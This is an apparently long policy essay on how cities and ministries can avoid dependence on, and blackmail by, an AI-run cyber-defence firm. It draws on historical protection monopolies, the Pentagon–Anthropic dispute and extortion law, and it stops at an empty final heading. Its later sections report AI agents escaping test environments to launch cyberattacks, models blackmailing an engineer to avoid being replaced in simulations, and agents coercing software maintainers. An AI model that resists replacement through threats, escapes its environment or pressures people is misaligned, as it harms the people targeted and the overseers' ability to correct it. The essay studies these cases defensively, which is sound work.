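On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. That makes it a consumer protection investigation rather than a monopoly case, although the FTC also enforces competition law. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that it began in the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

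The FTC studied competition in an earlier inquiry, begun in 2024, into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, writes that the new investigation does not focus on those partnerships. If the FTC finds that a company misled its customers about safety, it could seek penalties without defining a market or proving market power. A competitor suing the same company for monopolisation would still have to define the market and prove market power itself.

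## Keeping one firm from controlling security services

A monopolisation case against Firm A could take years, and the cities and ministries that buy its cyber defence would probably still rely on it for protection during that time. The competition authority would also need those customers as witnesses, and some might decide it is safer to say nothing. Public buyers therefore have to do much of what competition law does in other markets to preserve competition, starting before they depend on a single supplier.

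### Why protection differs from other products

A city that buys cyber defence reveals far more to its supplier than one that buys furniture. It has to show the supplier where its network is weak, which machines nobody has updated, and who can log in to what. The supplier needs this knowledge to do its job, and keeps it after the contract ends.

The supplier can also withhold its service when the city most needs it. A city can wait for late furniture or buy it elsewhere, but if Firm A stops watching the city's network, an attacker may get in the same night. Firm A's agents don't need to threaten anything, because an official who is thinking about suing the firm can see this risk without being told.

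Quality is also hard to judge. A year without a breach may mean that the defence worked or that nobody attacked, and the supplier writes most of the reports the city would need to find out which. A firm that guards a state's networks may also use its access to protect itself from the state. If prosecutors email each other about the date of a planned search of Firm A's offices, and Firm A filters that email for viruses, its agents could learn about the search in advance.

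### Protection rackets and the Sicilian Mafia

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the American sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) distinguishes racketeers from legitimate protectors by their control over the danger. A racketeer creates the danger and sells protection against it, while a legitimate protector provides protection that people need but has little control over the danger. Tilly spends most of the essay arguing that European states grew out of something close to a protection racket. He admits that the essay brings "no evidence worthy of the name", but the test is still useful to an investigator.

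The investigator could apply it to Firm A by looking at customers who left. An increase in attacks on them would prove little by itself, since losing a good defender has the same effect. It would be much more suspicious if the attackers used a weakness that only Firm A and the customer knew about, or if customers who moved to an equally capable rival were still attacked within weeks.

Tilly borrows an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane. A prince can defend his subjects for 50 million pounds but collects 75 million from them to do it, so he keeps 25 million, which Lane calls tribute. A merchant who pays his prince 10 pounds for access to markets, while his foreign competitors pay theirs 15 for the same access, gains a "protection rent" of 5 pounds. Lane thought that protection tends towards monopoly because large forces are cheaper for their size and competition between armed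 groups raises costs.

Only half of this argument applies to cyber defence. Firm A does benefit from size, since it learns from an attack on one client how to protect the others. But two cyber defence companies can compete without fighting each other, so a second supplier should push prices down in the usual way.

In *Sicilian Mafia*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta (1993) treats the Mafia as an industry that produces, promotes and sells private protection. His essay *Mafia* (Gambetta, 2000) explains how such an industry could arise. For centuries, Sicilians could not trust the law to be fair or to protect them, and they came to distrust one another in business as well. Mafiosi profited from this distrust by enforcing monopolies over land, water, markets and public works. Gambetta adds that protection against a real threat is often very hard to distinguish from protection against one that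 the protector created.

The academic blog Crooked Timber (2004) summarises Gambetta's point that mafiosi sometimes had an interest in letting an honest deal fail, because people who learned to trust each other would no longer need an enforcer. Firm A would have a similar interest in keeping public bodies from sharing warnings or building their own security teams. An auditor could check whether Firm A's threat reports give a ministry enough detail to fix a problem itself or only recommend buying more from the firm.

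### Nozick's dominant protective association

A protector can also gain a monopoly without cheating anyone, as the philosopher Robert Nozick describes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He begins with people who have no government and pay private agencies to protect their rights. When clients of different agencies quarrel, the agencies must fight or agree. According to Essential Scholars (2023), an introduction to Nozick's thought, agencies that always agree will probably merge to save money. If they keep fighting, one wins or they merge to stop the losses. Either way, a territory ends up with one dominant protective association, "something very much resembling a minimal state".

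Nozick meant this as a defence of the minimal state. He argued that the dominant association would owe protection to people who had not paid for it, as compensation for stopping them from enforcing their own rights. Critics object that a business may not fulfil a moral duty. In cyber defence, for example, a small town that cannot pay may go without protection.

Gambetta's history gives some reason to doubt that protection always ends in monopoly. In more than a century, the Sicilian Mafia neither dissolved nor came under the control of a single organisation that subdued the others. *From Wild West to the Godfather*, an economic study of private enforcement, describes outcomes ranging from self-defence, through competing specialists, to monopoly. It also describes weak states that never produced a mafia and strong states that failed to get rid of one. A public buyer benefits from being able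 to defend itself, even if it rarely does, because a protector then cannot charge much more than the buyer would spend doing the work itself.

AI could remove that ceiling. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, argues that societies will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. The leading developers are now a few months apart. But in an intelligence explosion like the one in the Apex AI scenario, that gap could grow until neither public institutions nor rival systems could defend against the leader's AI. The police and the military would then rely on one company and could no longer use the ordinary remedy of hiring another.

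### The East India Company's army

The best-known private army belonged to the English East India Company, which received a royal charter in 1600. Its forces won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, so it could pay soldiers from taxes as well as trade. In the early 19th century it had at least 200,000 soldiers, about twice as many as the British army. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) cites the company as an early example of a private body with state-like powers.

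Parliament took control slowly. It passed the first law regulating the company's government of India in 1773, when the company needed a large loan, and created a supervisory board in 1784. The company lost most of its trade monopoly in 1813 and the rest in 1833, but kept its army. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and Britain put down the rebellion with great violence. In 1858 Parliament transferred the company's territories and troops to the Crown, and in 1874 it dissolved the company.

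Public control of the army therefore came 85 years after the first regulation. The comparison with Firm A is loose, because the company conquered people who had no vote in Parliament, while a software supplier does not conquer anyone. But Parliament had the most leverage when the company was short of money, and a profitable security firm may never be in that position.

### The Pinkertons and the law of 1893

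Allan Pinkerton founded his detective agency in Chicago around 1850, and by the end of the century employers were hiring its armed guards against strikers. In July 1892 the Carnegie Steel Company brought about 300 of them by barge to its plant in Homestead, Pennsylvania. The guards and the workers fought for a day, and at least ten people died. Both houses of Congress investigated, and in 1893 they passed the Anti-Pinkerton Act, which bars the federal government from employing anyone who works for the agency or a "similar organization".

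The law is still in force but has achieved little. It never stopped private companies from hiring the Pinkertons, who continued to spy on unions until the 1930s. In 1977 a federal appeals court ruled that an organisation counts as "similar" under the law only if it offers quasi-military armed forces for hire, so the government can use ordinary guard companies.

The wording would be even less useful against an AI-directed firm, because it applies to individuals the organisation employs, and Firm A might employ almost nobody. A modern version should cover services, including software, and define the forbidden activity instead of naming one notorious company.

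### Cyber defence with restricted models

The most capable AI systems for cyber defence are not on general sale. Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk in September 2026 and reserved its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests.

There is a good case for these restrictions. A model that finds a hidden flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or help a criminal break in. If defenders get the model first, they can fix the worst flaws before attackers have an equally capable tool. The cyberattacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's escaped agents show that the danger is real.

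The same restrictions let a few companies choose who is defended. A bank with access to a restricted model can repair its systems months before a competitor without it. In Lane's terms, the bank earns a protection rent, and the developer decides who receives it. Governments, which used to arrange this kind of protection with one another, now depend on such choices too. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI lists cyber defence partnerships with allies including Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

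Both readings can be right, because someone has to control access to a dangerous tool, and whoever does gains power. If open models trail the leading ones by about six months, as Goldstein and Salib estimate, the power that comes from controlling access to any one model should also be brief, though a longer lead would extend it.

Putting the government in charge of the list of approved users would solve only part of the problem. Officials could refuse a hospital or a newspaper for political reasons, and a federal judge found in August 2026 that the Pentagon had punished an AI company for its public criticism. A better arrangement would include published criteria, written reasons for each refusal and an appeal to someone independent of both the developer and the ministry. Restrictions should expire unless the developer can show that the danger persists. The US National Security Agency runs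 voluntary tests of models under an executive order of June 2. These tests can show how dangerous a model is, but they don't determine who may use it.

### Police and surveillance software

Police departments tend to become dependent on the company that stores their body camera recordings. A department usually stores them with the company that sold it the cameras and must keep many of them for years, so switching to another company's cameras also means moving the evidence or paying for two systems.

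Axon, the US market leader in police body cameras, bought a competitor, Vievu, in 2018. The FTC sued in January 2020, alleging that the purchase reduced competition to supply large police departments. Axon challenged the constitutionality of the FTC's procedures, and in April 2023 the Supreme Court allowed it to pursue that challenge in an ordinary federal court. The FTC dropped its case in October 2023, more than five years after the purchase, without a ruling on whether the merger was unlawful. A city waiting for the result would have had to renew or replace its cameras in the meantime.

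Switching analysis software can be harder than switching data storage. In 2017 BuzzFeed News reported that the New York police were replacing software from the data company Palantir and that the two sides disagreed about how the department could export its past analysis in a usable form. The department owned its raw records, but the connections its officers had drawn between people, cars and addresses were much harder to transfer.

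Police software also affects people who didn't choose it. If an AI agent wrongly connects someone to a crime, that person's lawyer needs to know how it reached its conclusion, and a police department that cannot inspect its supplier's system would struggle to explain it in court. Singh and Reuel warn that closed models keep governments from monitoring the systems they rely on, and that facial recognition and predictive policing raise doubts about whether states can protect civil liberties.

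### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute over Claude shows how a government and its AI vendor can depend on each other. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million and excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful purposes" and refused to let a private vendor decide how it operates. Negotiations broke down in February 2026. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for foreign adversaries.

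The Pentagon issued designations under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue twice. According to the company's brief to the appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026), that court was reviewing the designation under a general law on federal purchasing, and a separate case in California challenged the one under a military statute.

Anthropic won in California on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on four of five claims and called the designation challenged there "illegal and baseless." She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, and that its risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic could easily have corrected if asked. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep Claude. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon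 could still change suppliers by lawful means.

Anthropic lost in Washington on September 25, when a panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary.

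This standard could cover many suppliers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivering it. The court accepted that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. Any company that trains and updates a closed model could influence it in the same way. The ruling makes it easier for a ministry to remove Firm A, but the ministry could just as easily remove a supplier merely because a contract term is inconvenient.

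The case may not be over, because Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear it. The government urged the judges on November 18 to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

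Supporters of the Pentagon have a serious argument that is separate from the retaliation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agrees that the words "national security" should not end judicial review, but he believes Judge Lin underrated the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on. Unlike a software company, an elected government answers to voters for its use of force.

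Anthropic's defenders can reply that it wrote its limits into a contract, so the Pentagon could read them and buy elsewhere. A hidden limit would be much more dangerous, because commanders might discover it only when the system failed them. OpenAI, the Pentagon's new supplier, also sets limits. Broadband Breakfast reports that its contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These terms overlap with those Anthropic insisted on, though the wording and enforcement may differ.

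Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says it was a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", regardless of who was right in its dispute with Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He argues that the leading model changes too often for soldiers to depend on one developer.

By September 10, about six and a half months after the break, 90% of the classified work had moved, and Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. He says users like the replacements, but he is defending his own decision. The speed is still impressive and shows that a buyer with money and other suppliers can leave, though a city would have less money and fewer suppliers to choose from.

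### Mapping what the city depends on

A public buyer should begin by listing everything it could not do if a supplier stopped service tonight. For each function, the buyer should record the supplier, the underlying AI model, the cloud provider, and the people who hold the passwords and encryption keys. It should also estimate how long a replacement would take and what would happen in the first hour, day and week without one.

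A city might buy its network defence and its emergency call software from different companies and overlook that both rent the same model. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how this dependence can cause harm. The Pentagon could bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it, so a contractor could lose a key component because of a dispute between two other parties. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models face breaches of contract and disrupted services.

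### Keeping core functions in public hands

Some work should stay with officials even if Firm A would do it better. The city should hold its own encryption keys, keep a separate copy of its security logs, and be able to disconnect Firm A without asking Firm A's agents. Officials should also decide whom the police watch, whom they arrest, and what counts as an emergency. Under US federal policy, only public employees may perform "inherently governmental" functions, and agencies must keep enough skilled staff to control the contractors they use.

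The in-house team can be less capable than Firm A, as long as it can read the logs, question a threat report and keep essential services running for a few weeks. Skilled people are expensive, though, and Firm A can offer them higher salaries. Smaller cities could share a team, or rely on a national agency if it has the capacity to help many of them during the same attack.

### Paying for a second supplier

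A customer is locked in to a supplier when leaving costs more than staying. Suppose a city pays Firm A $50 million a year for five years, and leaving would cost $120 million for new equipment, moving data, retraining staff and running two systems during the change. Firm A can raise prices or cut service by up to $120 million in total before the city would be better off leaving. Over five years, that is $24 million a year, equivalent to a 48% price increase.

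If the city also hires a second supplier for $10 million a year, another company will know its network and already run part of it. Suppose this cuts the cost of leaving the first supplier to $20 million. Over five years, the city would spend $50 million on the second supplier and reduce its exposure by $100 million.

| Over five years | Firm A alone | Firm A and a second supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Regular payments | $250 million | $300 million |
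| Cost of leaving, which Firm A can exploit | $120 million | $20 million |
| Total if Firm A exploits all of it | $370 million | $320 million |

The second supplier works like insurance. With it, the city pays $50 million more if Firm A behaves well and $50 million less if Firm A squeezes the city as hard as possible. If those were the only two outcomes, the purchase would save money on average whenever the chance of a squeeze was above 50%. That threshold is high, but the second supplier can lower it by doing useful work in the meantime. If it takes over tasks for which Firm A charged $6 million a year, the net cost falls to $4 million a year, or $20 million over five years, and the threshold drops to 20%.

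These sums also leave out a risk particular to security, which is that the city may be exposed to attack while it changes suppliers. If it expected the move to add $60 million in damage from attacks, it would accept up to $180 million in overcharges before leaving Firm A. A second supplier that already guards part of the network would shorten the period of exposure, so it is worth more than the value in the table. The city should also put some value on being able to prosecute Firm A without fear, although this has no market price.

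With a second supplier, another company learns the city's weaknesses and attackers gain another way in. The city can limit these risks by giving each supplier its own part of the network and sharing only what both need. The second supplier must also run on a different model and cloud, or it will fail at the same time as Firm A.

All of this assumes that a comparable second supplier exists. Planned Obsolescence considers keeping several AI companies at the same level but finds that this conflicts with safety, because a tighter race leaves developers less time to make their systems reliable. Keeping the companies level is also difficult. If one company's system pulls far ahead, the city's second supplier may be able to answer calls but unable to stop attacks, and the city then cannot solve the problem through its purchasing.

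### Securing the data and the right to take over

The contract should give the city its data, including logs, alerts, settings and analysis, in a format that other suppliers can read. It should require Firm A to deliver a fresh copy regularly, because a firm in a dispute has an incentive to delay. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers and prohibits switching charges from January 2027. It places fewer obligations on providers of custom-built services.

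The city also needs "step-in rights", which let a customer run a service itself, or appoint someone to run it, when the supplier fails. The contract should list the events that trigger them, such as a long outage, a criminal charge, a refusal to hand over records, or the loss of the supplier's licence to use its AI model.

A customer that takes over a service from an ordinary company usually takes over the staff too, but an AI-directed firm may have none. The city would need the agents' instructions, their saved notes, their access to tools, and permission from the model's developer to keep running them. The developer is not a party to the city's contract with Firm A, so the city should get that permission in writing at the start. The city should also have its own technicians review the instructions before restarting the agents, since the instructions may contain the problem that made it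 want to step in.

Courts may not help a buyer or a supplier that left these questions open. The D.C. Circuit denied Anthropic's request to suspend the company's designation after weighing the financial harm to one company against interfering with military supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A judge would probably also be reluctant to change who runs a city's defences during a cyberattack.

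### Rehearsing the departure

A city cannot confirm that leaving Firm A would cost $20 million until it has tried. Once a year, it could move one small live service, such as the library network, from Firm A to the second supplier and run it there for a week. Officials should record how long the move took, what broke, which data did not arrive and whether they needed Firm A's help. A harder exercise would start without notice and assume Firm A refuses to cooperate.

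The rehearsal should test the quality of the work as well as whether the new system runs. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the gap less to the models than to the military's platform, which cannot run agents or connect to an inbox. A migration report that counted only the share of work moved would not show this kind of loss.

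If the exercise shows that leaving would cost $70 million, the second supplier, at $50 million, has reduced the city's exposure by only $50 million, and the city should renegotiate or give that supplier more of the network. The best time is before Firm A's contract comes up for renewal, while Firm A still has to compete for the next five-year term.

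## Detecting and countering blackmail of officials

A second supplier gives the city another way to protect its networks, but Firm A can still pressure the official who decides whether to renew its contract. If the firm's agents filter that official's email, they may have read about an affair, a debt or an undeclared gift. Threatening to reveal such a secret unless the official meets a demand is blackmail, a form of extortion. Extortion also includes threats of violence or financial harm.

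### How a threat makes a bribe cheaper

Economists have mostly treated political influence as something that interest groups buy. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) adds threats to the theory. The title is Spanish for "silver or lead", the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and other officials. The threats it covers include smear campaigns and baseless lawsuits as well as violence.

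Suppose an official could steer a contract to a company in return for a bribe, with a 10% chance of being caught and a $500,000 penalty. The expected cost is $50,000, so an official who cares only about money will want at least that much. Now suppose the company also threatens that, if the official refuses, it will reveal a secret that would do the official $40,000 worth of harm. The bribe then only has to cover the remaining $10,000. In general, the official accepts if b ≥ c − p, where b is the bribe, c the expected cost of the corrupt act and p the harm threatened.

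A company has to carry out a threat only if the official refuses, so threats make smaller decisions worth corrupting. If a threat lowers the bribe an official will accept from $50,000 to $10,000, a favour worth $30,000 to the company becomes worth buying. Some officials will still refuse, because they are honest or because someone is watching them. If one in five refuses, and carrying out the threat costs $20,000, the company's expected cost is $12,000 and its expected gain from the favour is $24,000.

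So threats should lead to more corruption and smaller bribes. An investigator who looks only for large unexplained payments could easily miss an official who received little or nothing.

The theory assumes that officials believe the threat. They may doubt a blackmailer's threat, because a blackmailer who publishes the secret loses all hold over the victim and may get caught. But a blackmailer with secrets about many officials can publish one official's secret to frighten the others.

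### Who still wants the job

If the official in the example earns $120,000 a year, the threat leaves the official with the equivalent of $80,000 whether or not they take the bribe. Refusing brings $40,000 of threatened harm, while accepting brings in $10,000 but carries a risk worth $50,000. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that people who could earn more than $80,000 elsewhere will not apply, so the public gets less able officials. This does not happen when companies can only offer bribes, because the bribe at least covers the official's costs.

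Equating ability with private-sector pay is crude, and it ignores people who take public jobs out of conviction. But threats can drive officials from office. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors resign. Two months later, 222 mayors had resigned and two were dead.

Candidates with nothing to hide have less to fear from blackmail, but they are still vulnerable because blackmailers can invent secrets.

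The theory also suggests a defence that doesn't depend on catching anyone, which is to limit how much money each official controls. Threats stop being worthwhile when that amount is too small to cover the cost of making them. If a city requires two officials from different departments to approve a large contract, a blackmailer has to find a secret about each of them.

### Montesinos and his videotapes

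In Peru in the 1990s, Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, combined bribes and threats on a national scale. He paid legislators, judges and media owners to keep the government in power, made them sign receipts and had the meetings videotaped. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to calculate what he paid to disable each check on the government.

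| Recipients | Typical monthly payment | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 for a majority in Congress |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000, partly a guess |
| Owners of the three largest private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all bribed channels |

McMillan and Zoido infer from these prices that television was the strongest check. Montesinos needed only some of the legislators and judges, so he could choose the cheap ones. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, and according to an earlier draft of their paper, Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to change sides and five more to stay in their parties as informants. With television, however, a single popular channel outside his control could expose the whole scheme, so every owner had a strong bargaining position.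 The owners were also richer than the judges, so the prices probably exaggerate how much stronger a check television was.

The tapes kept people loyal because anyone who turned on Montesinos risked exposure. Fujimori could not safely dismiss him. But the tapes were awkward to use because they also incriminated Montesinos. He also used ordinary blackmail. His agents hid cameras in a brothel, and he reportedly used the recordings against military officers.

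On September 14, 2000, the opposition congressman Fernando Olivera played one of the tapes at a press conference. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to switch sides. Montesinos told the television owners to play the story down and warned them that they would fall with him. But Channel N, a small cable channel he had not bought, showed the tape repeatedly, and the other channels followed. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against about 1,600 Peruvians and used the records that Montesinos had kept to control them as evidence.

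Peru supports the theory only in part. Montesinos commanded a secret police force, which companies normally lack, and he relied much more on money than on threats. He also haggled, offering one congressman "five" and agreeing when the man asked for 20 a month. McMillan and Zoido suggest that he avoided threatening prominent people because others might then have refused to deal with him. A company that wants long relationships with officials has the same reason to avoid threats.

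### Hoover's files

A blackmailer may not need to make a threat. J. Edgar Hoover led the FBI from 1924 until his death in 1972, under eight presidents, and kept sensitive files on politicians in his own office. William Sullivan, a former senior deputy, said that when the bureau learned something embarrassing about a senator, Hoover would send someone to tell the senator and promise to keep it quiet. Sullivan was a hostile witness, because Hoover had forced him out. But President Nixon, who wanted Hoover to retire, worried in 1971 that Hoover might bring the administration down with him. Congress later limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term.

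Firm A could pressure a minister by privately telling him that its agents had found compromising photographs on his phone and secured them. Prosecutors would struggle with such a case because Firm A demanded nothing, and the message might even be an honest security warning. To avoid having to guess whether a message is a threat or a warning, a public buyer can require Firm A to send all such messages to an independent security officer as well as to the person concerned.

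### The 2025 blackmail experiments

AI agents have blackmailed people in simulations without being told to. In one experiment, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the email of a fictional company. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. A city official who decided to replace Firm A while its agents still read the official's email would be in much the same position as the engineer.

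Aengus Lynch and colleagues then tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios for their 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

These rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would blackmail someone at work. The researchers deliberately left the models only two choices, failing or doing harm, and they said real workplaces usually offer other options. A human employee could complain to a manager or look for another job. Nolan also reports a version in which the model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most models did this, but Anthropic itself called the set-up "extremely contrived".

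Later work suggests that the lack of other options mattered a great deal. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Gomez, who gave ten models a way to raise their concerns with someone outside the conflict. Blackmail fell from 38.73% of runs to 1.21%. Lynch and colleagues found that forbidding harm reduced blackmail but did not end it. A city could therefore require Firm A to give its agents a channel to an independent reviewer. This would not solve the whole problem, because two models in Gomez's study used sensitive information as a threat even when nobody was about to replace them or change their goals.

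### What re-tests show

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The improvement is large, but a developer can also get a good score by training a model on questions that resemble the test. According to the longer version of that report, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained two production models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios of this kind. Sonnet 4.5 then hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

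Anthropic got better results by teaching models to explain why an action is wrong. In one set of experiments, training on example responses in which the AI resisted temptation reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons, misconduct fell to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. Because these conversations looked nothing like the test, this result is better evidence that the training changed the model's behavior in general.

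Kutasov and colleagues also found that the older Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a test of research sabotage when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A company that rents a model usually gives its agent its own name, so a buyer should test the agent under that name. Anthropic admits that its auditing cannot yet rule out its models taking catastrophic actions on their own initiative.

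Outside re-tests have had mixed results. In Hryszko's 3,000 trials on four models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded coercively in 41.5% of its trials. Rewording how the instructions described the model's relationship with people, without changing its goals or rules, reduced this to 19.0%. Some of the other models never used coercion. Hryszko's explanation, that training teaches models both to please users and to suspect them, is much more speculative than his measurements.

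*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario 24 times, six times with each of four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano, and found no harmful action. In at least half of these runs, however, the response broke off before the model had finished, although its reasoning pointed towards refusal. Six runs per model is also a small sample, since a model that blackmails 39% of the time would have about a 5% chance of not doing so in any of them. *Narration-of-Thought* warns that developers have known the published scenarios for so long that models may have learned to refuse those in particular. An evaluator who wants to know how Firm A's agents treat officials has to write new scenarios and keep them secret.

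### Two software maintainers under pressure

Two incidents in 2026 went beyond these scripted scenarios. In February, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting program. After a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. In July, in runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent used fake identities to pressure a maintainer.

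The incidents show that agents can turn against a person who stands in the way of a task, but neither is proven blackmail of an official. The targets maintained software and did not hold public office. In the matplotlib case, the agent published its attack without first offering to keep quiet, and outsiders cannot easily tell how far its owner steered it. Still, a maintainer who decides what goes into a public program is somewhat like an official who approves a purchase. Fake identities would be especially useful against elected officials, who could mistake one agent for many angry voters.

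### Finding secrets and inventing them

Digging through someone's private life used to take a lot of work. A person who reads one email a minute needs about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work, to get through 100,000 of them. An AI agent can do it in a small fraction of that time, and a security firm's agents may already be reading all the mail to look for viruses. This makes threats cheaper, and the theory of Dal Bó and colleagues predicts that cheaper threats lead to stronger threats, lower bribes and more decisions worth corrupting, perhaps including those of junior planners and school boards that nobody would have bothered to blackmail before.

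AI has also made it easier to fake compromising material. A fake recording can end an official's career if voters believe it in the week before an election, so the official may give in to blackmail despite knowing the recording is fake.

As people get used to convincing fakes, they may believe fewer recordings, which would somewhat weaken a threat to publish one. But this doubt also helps the guilty. If Peruvians had been used to fake videos in 2000, Kouri could have called the tape of him a forgery instead of claiming, as he did, that the $15,000 was a personal loan.

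### What the law covers

The Hobbs Act, the best-known US law against extortion, has a serious gap when the victim is an official, because it requires the blackmailer to seek property that the victim can hand over. In 2009, the general counsel of New York State's comptroller advised against putting state pension money into an investment fund. He then received anonymous emails threatening to reveal an alleged affair unless he changed his recommendation. Investigators traced some of them to the home of Giridhar Sekhar, a partner in the firm that managed the fund. A jury convicted Sekhar, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in 2013, holding that a recommendation is not property.

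If Firm A threatened an official to get a favourable recommendation, its lawyers would cite this case. Prosecutors could reply that the firm really wanted the city's payments, which are property, but they might prefer a different charge.

| Law | What it punishes | Main gap | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs Act (US) | Obtaining property through threats or fear | A recommendation is not property | 20 years |
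| Federal blackmail statute, section 873 | Demanding something valuable for not reporting a federal crime | Secrets that are not federal crimes, such as an affair | 1 year |
| Section 875(d) | Interstate threats to someone's reputation, made to extort something of value | Probably the same as the Hobbs Act | 2 years |
| Section 1505 | Using threats to obstruct a pending federal agency proceeding | State and city decisions | 5 years |
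| Theft Act 1968, section 21 (England and Wales) | An unwarranted demand with menaces, made for gain or to cause loss | Aims that involve no money or property | 14 years |

Section 1505 would suit a case where Firm A threatened an FTC investigator. If the firm threatened a city official, a prosecutor may need state law. New York, for example, has a separate crime of coercion, which covers forcing people to act against their will even if they hand over no property.

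English law covers Sekhar's conduct better. The blackmailer must be seeking money or property, but the Theft Act expressly says it doesn't matter what the victim is told to do. Demanding a recommendation that would earn the blackmailer fees is therefore enough. In both countries, threatening to publish something can be a crime even if it is a lie.

All these offences depend on someone's state of mind. If Firm A's owner told an AI agent to use the secret, the owner is an ordinary blackmailer. If the agent acted alone, the prosecutor faces the same difficulties over intent as in price-fixing cases. English law adds another difficulty, because whether a demand is unwarranted depends partly on what the person making it believes.

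### Detecting blackmail that nobody reports

Victims have a reason to stay silent, so an authority also has to look for signs of blackmail in officials' decisions. Suppose officials normally overrule their technical evaluators in 5% of tenders. In 40 tenders that Firm A won, they did so six times, always in its favour. At the normal rate, six or more would happen only about 1.4% of the time. The authority can start by reading those six files, though the pattern doesn't prove blackmail, since the officials may have taken bribes or simply rated the product more highly than the evaluators did.

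The authority should also look into sudden resignations and unexplained withdrawals from a case, particularly when several officials who dealt with the same company leave within a few months. It should compare the dates with Firm A's records of which mailboxes its agents searched, and for which names. A search for an official's name together with the word "divorce" is suspicious because virus filtering does not require it.

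Victims in different offices may each believe they are the only one. Staff at a single national reporting point could notice the same wording or demand in reports from several cities.

### Responding to a threat

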